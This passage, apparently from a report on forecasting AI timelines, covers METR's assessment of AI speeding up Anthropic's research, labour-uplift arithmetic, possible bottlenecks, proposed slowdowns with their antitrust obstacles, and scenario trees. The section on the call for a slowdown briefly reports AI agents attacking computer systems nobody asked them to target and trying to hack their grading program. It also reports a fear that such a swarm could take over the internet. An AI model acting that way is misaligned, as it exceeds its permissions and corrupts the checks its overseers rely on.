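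Forecasters give a range of values for each uncertain parameter, and the program runs the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The results form a probability distribution over dates. This is more systematic than the group's earlier method in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimated how much AI would multiply the speed of research at each milestone. The group later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

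The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The group originally based this estimate on time horizons, but nobody knows which time horizon would be enough. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two alternatives, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies. The group prefers coding uplift because its members are less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

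All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is only a partial check, because they share the rest of the model.

A simpler calculation uses coding uplift to estimate a date for the Automated Coder. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, subtracting one because an uplift of one means that AI provides no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of his estimates at a time affects the result.

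| Assumption | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

Of the inputs in this table, today's uplift affects the date most. By comparison, raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the date by only four months. Researchers could in principle measure today's uplift now, but the value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR believes underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The value of 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate the uplift. The doubling time of 3.5 months also relies on staff surveys.

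People using the full model can disagree by much more. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. According to METR's *Notes*, a simplified eight-parameter version by METR's Thomas Kwa had put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

The August version also includes a delay that the earlier one left out. Researchers who discover a better algorithm usually have to train a new model before they can benefit from it. Adding this delay made very fast acceleration less likely.

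### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

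METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

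When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A forecaster studying the whole industry can't assume that everyone's progress has doubled.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this might change.

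Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted information, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that the company wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Even the people who saw the redacted material were unsure how to interpret much of it.

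Other details affect how much to trust the assessment. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contributions. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

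Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

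The AECI data might also have an explanation that involves little or no feedback. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024. This happened around the time companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to teach models to reason. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, so the company may have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

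If so, progress might continue at the new rate, but nothing in particular would make it accelerate further. The public data can't rule this out, especially since METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. The case for AI as the main cause today rests largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Alternatively, one exceptional model may have produced much of the increase. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the AECI scores and found that they fit well with a one-off jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including more unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that these models make a single jump a less convincing explanation.

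The assessment also tested the AI Futures Model, which did badly. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it added about 0.7, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues report that in August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median SAR date of February 2027. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. A simpler extrapolation of research taste, which assumed that automation would cause no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. The faster recent pace therefore leads to an early date even without a stronger feedback loop.

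Discarding simulations that don't match new evidence is sensible if the model is basically sound. But the simulations that remain were unlikely outcomes of a model that had just made a large error, and some may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The result also depends on a guess about the role of AI that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

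AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling it would take a labour uplift of about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the fact that researchers improve algorithms, while progress also depends on training compute. Since training compute was not growing any faster, better algorithms must have provided all the extra progress. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, their contribution has to triple for the total to double:

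0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

If they normally account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step also assumes that the AECI is a good measure of effective compute.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula called a Cobb–Douglas function and assumes that the two matter equally:

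speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, so the uplift is between 4 and 9. This range depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, the range would be about 3 to 5, and if it had one-third, the range would be 8 to 27.

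Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and adding more computing power. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may have reached about 10 after several months. This step is a judgement, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

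An uplift of 10 means that researchers get as much done as if they could think, read, code and hold meetings ten times as fast. That is more than ten times as many staff would achieve, because large teams spend time coordinating and some work has to be done in sequence.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The match only weakly supports that estimate. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In April, when Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up across all their work very unlikely.

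Estimates based on the amount of code are also lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase implied a researcher uplift of more than 2 if the code was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

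Someone who finds an uplift of 10 unbelievable can use Cotra's arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. If doubling overall progress requires AI to make researchers about ten times as fast, and they are clearly not that fast, AI probably hasn't doubled progress. Better training methods or a misleading index would then have to explain more of the increase. To settle this, researchers would need to measure uplift without relying on what staff say about themselves.

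### What could limit the loop

A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for an experiment to finish. Some economists believe that research labour and computing power for experiments are like bicycle frames and wheels, where more of one is little use without more of the other. On this view, AI could add an enormous amount of labour without speeding up progress much. Cotra's formula assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power more easily than this. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to measure how easily companies can substitute labour for computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

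METR's findings are evidence against the strictest version of this argument. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reasons in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if extra labour hardly helped, Anthropic's progress could not have doubled mainly because of AI while training compute grew no faster than before. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power would limit the loop later, once progress was several times faster than today. METR's assessment doesn't test that possibility.

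Some algorithms may also work only in very large models. Researchers might then need ever larger training runs to discover or use them, however much AI labour they had. This would make the loop much harder to sustain on a fixed amount of computing power.

AI companies can respond to a shortage by buying more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and leads to better AI. This is a second feedback loop, in addition to the one that runs through research. Cunningham and colleagues say this second loop is clearly already operating within individual companies, but they expect the wider economic effects to be slower.

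A bottleneck could also come from the parts of AI development that AI is bad at. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI cut the computing power needed for one process to almost nothing but could not improve the other, training would still need about half as much as before. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further improvements can at most double that efficiency. In both cases, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

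AI learns most easily from tasks with clear, cheap tests. A company can quickly check whether a change makes a model run faster, but checking whether a new model design is better may require a large, expensive training run. AI might therefore make rapid progress on speeding up models and much less on designing better ones.

The same problem limits how far METR's result applies outside AI research. The benchmarks behind it consist of well-specified tasks, and the latest models score close to full marks on many of them. AI could become much better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms without improving as quickly at running a business or treating patients, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. The loop could still sustain itself, because it needs only the skills used in AI research, but a forecast based on it would exaggerate the effect on the economy. However,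 Cunningham and colleagues think progress on easy-to-check tasks might eventually spread to other tasks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully assess this finding, which would otherwise be strong evidence, because Anthropic redacted METR's discussion of several specific bottlenecks.

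Davidson separates two questions that forecasts often combine: when AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will keep accelerating after that. He thinks METR's results are strong evidence that automation will come sooner than he expected. They only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating, which he thinks "could still go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress much faster than it is today.

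## How can a forecast include a pause, regulation or public resistance?

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI on purpose. On that assumption, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 between 35% and 65%. To make a prediction that doesn't depend on this assumption, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a deliberate slowdown is and how long it would delay TED-AI. These estimates come mostly from judgement because there is no long trend to extrapolate.

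### How society can slow AI

Companies can hold back their own work, governments can impose limits, opponents can block data centres, and customers or courts can limit how people use AI. Some of these actions delay the development of more capable AI, while others mainly delay its deployment.

| Route | Effect on capability | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restraint by companies | A delay, if they slow research or training | A delay, even if they only hold back finished models |
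| Government mandates | A delay, if the rules cover research or training | A delay, if the rules cover release or sale |
| Opposition to data centres | A delay, because experiments and training need chips | A delay, because serving customers needs chips too |
| Refusal to use AI, or legal liability | Mostly indirect, through lost revenue | The main effect |

A pause may delay capability or only deployment, as two decisions from 2026 show. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). That would delay capability. Anthropic had earlier withheld its Mythos model from release, which delays deployment but may not delay capability, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

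If one company slows its research, its competitors may continue. If the second-best company is two months behind the leader, a year-long pause by the leader might delay a milestone by only about two months. A forecaster therefore has to consider who else is close to the frontier and whether they would slow down too.

Liability mainly affects deployment. A company that expects to pay for its AI's mistakes will be more careful about what it sells, and a hospital or bank with the same worry will be more careful about what it buys. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Both think liability is necessary but not enough to ensure safety.

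Liability and public refusal can also slow progress in AI capabilities. If customers stay away, developers earn less revenue, which would weaken the financial feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The effect would probably be delayed, because investors can cover a shortfall for a while.

### The call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Also, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work.

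The incident did little damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

He thinks slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes an extra year or two spent making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He does not ask companies to stop training models, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

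His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step doesn't slow AI by itself, but it lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises to slow down.

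The idea already had support inside the industry. In July, staff from several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). After Amodei's essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic.

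Public agreement among chief executives is weak evidence that a slowdown will follow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and investors to its rivals. Most proposals therefore rely on several companies slowing down together, which may be illegal.

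### The antitrust obstacle

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can improve its own products as slowly as it likes, but if several competitors agree to do so, customers may be able to sue them for restricting competition.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

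On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

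The companies have found little sympathy in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted their sincerity in asking for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. By "moat-digging", the administration means trying to keep competitors out. Some critics of the industry are equally suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

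The companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them more room to do so than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law already covers this kind of cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies can't ask for an individual exemption in the European Union, which abolished them in 2004.

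All this lowers the probability of an explicit agreement between companies, at least until a court or regulator clarifies what they may do. It has much less effect on the other routes. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, and it is much less of a problem if a government orders every company to slow down, because they would then be obeying the law instead of a private agreement. The plaintiffs stress that no agency had required the companies' conduct.

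### Betting on a pause

Some traders thought Anthropic might pause AI training on its own. On 10 October 2026, the price on the betting site Polymarket implied a 40% chance that the company would pause by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

No lasting halt followed. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely, so evidently it had not stopped by then. A pause of a few days in October might still have satisfied the bet, depending on the bet's terms.

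If the bet resolved as "no", the 40% price gets a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 20%. But even a perfectly accurate price would be hard to use in a forecast of TED-AI, because one company could pause for a week and then catch up, leaving the date almost unchanged. To be useful, the question would have to cover how long the pause lasted and what the company's competitors did.

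### Government restrictions

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

Experts who expected a restriction soon thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that AI had reached a dangerous level. They also pointed to powers the EU would gain under its AI Act in August 2026. Experts who expected a restriction later thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a product and rarely intervene before its release.

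On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Parekh writes that the models were off the market for twenty days. The order did not count as a "yes" because Anthropic had already released both models, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted drastic government action that summer would have received no credit for it.

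The wording is defensible because a question needs a clear boundary, but it means the LEAP figures understate the chance of government intervention in general. The figures also don't measure how much governments will delay advances in capability, because a company that can't release a model can still use it to develop the next one.

Rules that delay capability would have to apply to companies' internal work. In November, Amodei proposed five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The first three could delay a release for as long as the checks take, but only the last two directly target the pace of research.

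ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement to reach would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects a deal to test models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. If he is right about the order, the agreements most likely to happen have the smallest chance of delaying TED-AI.

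### Slower growth in computing power

Opposition to data centres is easier to model than a law or a pause, because forecasters can express it as a change in computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model that converts any path of computing power into a path for METR's time horizon. They designed it for slowdowns in general, including those caused by a shortage of money, so the same calculation works for one caused by protests.

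The model has three steps:

1. An AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
2. The algorithmic part of effective compute improves through experiments. Its growth rate therefore depends on how fast the computing power for experiments grows, with an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.
3. If computing power for training and experiments grows at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power.

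The forecast then needs only one formula, where each term is an exponential growth rate:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. If the growth rate of computing power halved, the time horizon would double every 14 months. Growing from 12 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings. That is about 27 months at the old rate and 53 months at the slower one, a delay of a little over two years.

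Whitfill and his co-authors applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before growth slows.

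To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used nearly the same algorithms and varied the computing power. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, although it levelled off a little for the largest models. Two families are not much evidence either way, but if the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with the delay to a one-week time horizon, for example, being seven years instead of two.

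The effect of protests depends on whether they postpone data centres or reduce the growth rate of computing power. If every new data centre opened six months late, computing power and the time horizon would each reach a given level six months later. If the growth rate were permanently lower, the delay would keep getting longer. Companies can also build elsewhere when they meet local opposition, so a count of rejected projects would overstate the loss of computing power.

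The 2033 date already looks too late. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon should have taken about nine months to grow from nearly 5 hours to 12, but it took about three, between November 2025 and February 2026. Individual estimates of the time horizon are imprecise, but the difference between nine months and three is large.

METR's November assessment is a more serious problem for the model, which assumes that the supply of computing power, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. If AI's help with research caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, as METR believes, the simple version of the model can't account for it. The model came with a warning that it would hold only until AI research could accelerate through software alone.

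One version of the model includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. In that version, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers also run on chips, so a chip shortage would reduce the supply of AI labour as well as the number of experiments. Opposition to data centres could therefore still cause substantial delays, even though the original dates are outdated.

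### The Swift Centre panel

In December 2026 a panel of professional forecasters estimated the total delay from deliberate slowdowns. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned the forecast from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. The panelists gave the probability that a slowdown would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They answered once for slowdowns imposed by the US government and once for deliberate slowdowns of any kind, including voluntary ones.

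Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel's pooled forecast gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowdowns of all kinds would delay TED-AI by a year or more. The panel therefore thought it unlikely that the world would get even one year of the "year or two" that Amodei wanted.

A delay of one month is a much lower threshold, and some forecasters thought the safety measures companies had already taken might add up to that much. But the panel split over whether the US government would impose a delay of at least one month. Four forecasters put the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%, so the average of about 45% doesn't match any of their estimates.

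The lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest. If it arrives within a year or so, the government has little time to pass a law and enforce it.

Much of the forecasters' disagreement about longer delays was about how quickly China would catch up and how likely it was to agree to slow down too. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and stop work for two years. A Chinese company could then reach TED-AI first, about six months later than the Americans would have. The delay might be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, and it could last the full two years if China agreed to slow down as well.

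Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay also varied widely, from 17% to 80%. Multiplying the pooled 19% by these estimates gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

Several forecasters thought a long slowdown would require government action, because persuading every company near the frontier to slow down is much harder than persuading one or two. They thought governments were more likely to act after a catastrophe caused by AI. People in the field call such a catastrophe a "warning shot" if it alarms the public but isn't bad enough to prevent a response. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei, but it caused too little harm to force governments to act.

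The panel thought US state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt a slowdown but less able to cause a major delay. Federal action would need the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress, so forecasts of a federal mandate depend heavily on the president's views.

Oscar suggests that the panel may have underrated how one slowdown can lead to another. A short pause could give companies and governments time to agree on a longer one. Oscar treats the panel's results as one important input but doesn't fully defer to them. That seems reasonable, since generalist forecasters often do well on near-term questions, but this panel was small and had no comparable events to learn from.

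### Adding the delay to a forecast

Oscar used the panel's answers to adjust the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecast. Oscar first took each forecaster's August 2026 distribution of dates for TED-AI and shifted it to match that person's November median and probability of arrival by the end of 2027. Oscar then filled in the gaps between the four thresholds in the Swift panel's pooled forecast and added a random delay drawn from it. These delays had a mean of about eight months and a median of about four.

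The adjustment moved the median date for TED-AI back by seven to nine months, even though half of the delays are shorter than about four months. The shift can be larger than the median delay because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that without a slowdown, TED-AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 60 months, so the median is 30 months away. Suppose also that a slowdown adds a delay of 1, 3, 4, 8 or 24 months, each equally likely. These delays have a median of four months and a mean of eight, like the Swift panel's. With a one-month delay, the chance that TED-AI arrives within 34 months is 33 out of 60, or 55%. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

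| Delay | Chance of arrival within 34 months | Chance of arrival within 38 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 55% | 62% |
| 3 months | 52% | 58% |
| 4 months | 50% | 57% |
| 8 months | 43% | 50% |
| 24 months | 17% | 23% |
| Average | 43% | 50% |

The chance of arrival reaches 50% at month 38, so the median moves from month 30 by eight months, the mean delay. Adding the median delay of four months would give month 34, but the chance of arrival by then is only 43%. That chance is an average over the possible delays, and the 24-month delay lowers it much more than the short delays raise it.

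The shift in the median matches the mean delay exactly here because the invented forecast is flat. In a real forecast, the shift can be larger than the mean delay if dates just before the median are more likely than dates just after it. It can also be smaller, because even a very long delay can't push the chance of arrival by a given date below zero. Oscar's result of seven to nine months is close to the mean delay of about eight.

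A rare, long slowdown can therefore matter more to the forecast than a likely, short one. In the example, removing the 24-month delay and keeping the other four would cut the mean delay from eight months to four. So the panel's least certain answers, about delays of a year or more, strongly influence the adjusted date.

The change in the median can also matter more than it seems. Oscar gives the example of someone who puts the chance that TED-AI will not have arrived by the end of 2028 at 20% without a slowdown and 40% with one. For that person, a project that is useful only if TED-AI arrives after 2028 becomes about twice as valuable.

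### What the adjustment leaves out

Adding the Swift forecasters' one-month delay to the AI Futures Project's forecast may count some delays twice. The forecast assumes no more deliberate slowdown than in the recent past, so its trends already include the effects of recent restraint, and some of the Swift forecasters counted existing measures towards their one-month delay. The error is probably small compared with the uncertainty about longer delays.

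A larger problem is that the calculation adds the same range of delays to every possible date for TED-AI, so it treats a slowdown as equally likely whether TED-AI would otherwise arrive in 2027 or 2040. The Swift panel's own answers cast doubt on this, since the forecasters who expected TED-AI soonest tended to give a lower chance of a government mandate. The AI Futures Project also expects TED-AI soon, so the pooled delay may be too long for its forecast.

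Very fast progress could also make a slowdown more likely, because it would frighten people and might cause more accidents, which would give governments a stronger reason to act. Oscar expects this effect to be weaker than the effect of having less time to act. If so, slowdowns would mostly delay TED-AI in scenarios where it was already going to arrive late, and the chance of it arriving very soon would fall by less than it does in the adjusted forecast.

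## How are the two pressures combined in a scenario tree?

A scenario tree splits the future at one event, then splits each branch again at the next, with separate probabilities on each branch. This lets the chance of a slowdown depend on how fast AI improves, which a single range of delays cannot do.

### Building the tree

A forecaster builds a tree in five steps:

1. Choose events that outsiders can check, each with a deadline. "Society turns against AI" is too vague. "Congress passes a law limiting the size of training runs by July 2027" would work.
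2. Put the events in order, usually the order in which they would happen.
3. Give each branch a probability, assuming that everything before it on the path has happened. At every split, the probabilities must add up to 100%.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path.
5. Add up the paths that lead to the outcome of interest.

The simplest tree that includes both pressures has two events. The first is whether TED-AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody slowed it down. This example uses a 50% chance, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. The second is whether a deliberate slowdown delays TED-AI by at least a year. The Swift Centre panel gave this a 19% chance. In December 2026, only about a year remains before 2028, so a year's delay would push nearly every arrival into 2028 or later.

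| Without a slowdown, TED-AI would arrive | Year's delay? | Calculation | Probability | TED-AI before 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 (fast branch) | No | 0.50 × 0.81 | 40.5% | Yes |
| Before 2028 (fast branch) | Yes | 0.50 × 0.19 | 9.5% | No |
| Later or never (slower branch) | No | 0.50 × 0.81 | 40.5% | No |
| Later or never (slower branch) | Yes | 0.50 × 0.19 | 9.5% | No |

TED-AI arrives before 2028 only on the first path, so its probability is about 40%, ten points lower than in the no-slowdown forecast.

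This version uses a 19% chance of a slowdown on both branches, which treats that chance as independent of the speed of progress. But the panel's 19% is an average over all the ways AI might progress, and many different pairs of branch probabilities would give the same average.

| Assumption | Chance of delay, fast branch | Chance of delay, slower branch | TED-AI before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed makes no difference | 19% | 19% | about 40% |
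| Fast progress provokes a slowdown | 30% | 8% | 35% |
| Fast progress leaves too little time for one | 8% | 30% | 46% |

The answer could be as low as 31%, if slowdowns happen only on the fast branch, or as high as 50%, if they happen only on the slower one. Even if the 50% and the 19% were certain to be right, this 19-point range would remain.

The best evidence on this dependence is thin. Forecasters on the Swift Centre panel who gave earlier dates tended to give lower chances of a mandate. This supports the 46% version, but it comes from comparing different people, who may also disagree about politics. A better method would be to ask each forecaster how likely a year's delay is if TED-AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, and how likely it is if TED-AI would otherwise arrive later.

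The small tree ignores shorter delays. A six-month delay would be enough to push an arrival from late 2027 into 2028, so all three answers are a little too high. Adding branches for shorter delays would fix this.

The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that nobody could check after a slowdown which branch the world had been on. A forecaster could replace the first event with something visible before a slowdown is likely to take effect, such as METR's time horizon passing a certain length by March 2027. Outsiders could then score every split, but the tree would need another split because a long time horizon is not the same as TED-AI.

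### Extending the tree to the economy

The tree needs another level to also cover growth and jobs. The survey by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities provides forecasts for that level.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, so the sample may over-represent people with a strong interest in the subject. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the group they had invited.

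Besides the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, participants forecast the economy in each scenario. The economists' median answers were:

| Forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8% | 13% | 24% | 10% |

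The last column contains the economists' direct forecasts, made without assuming any scenario. A reader can check the growth figure by adding across the branches. With the economists' average probabilities for the three scenarios, the tree implies growth of:

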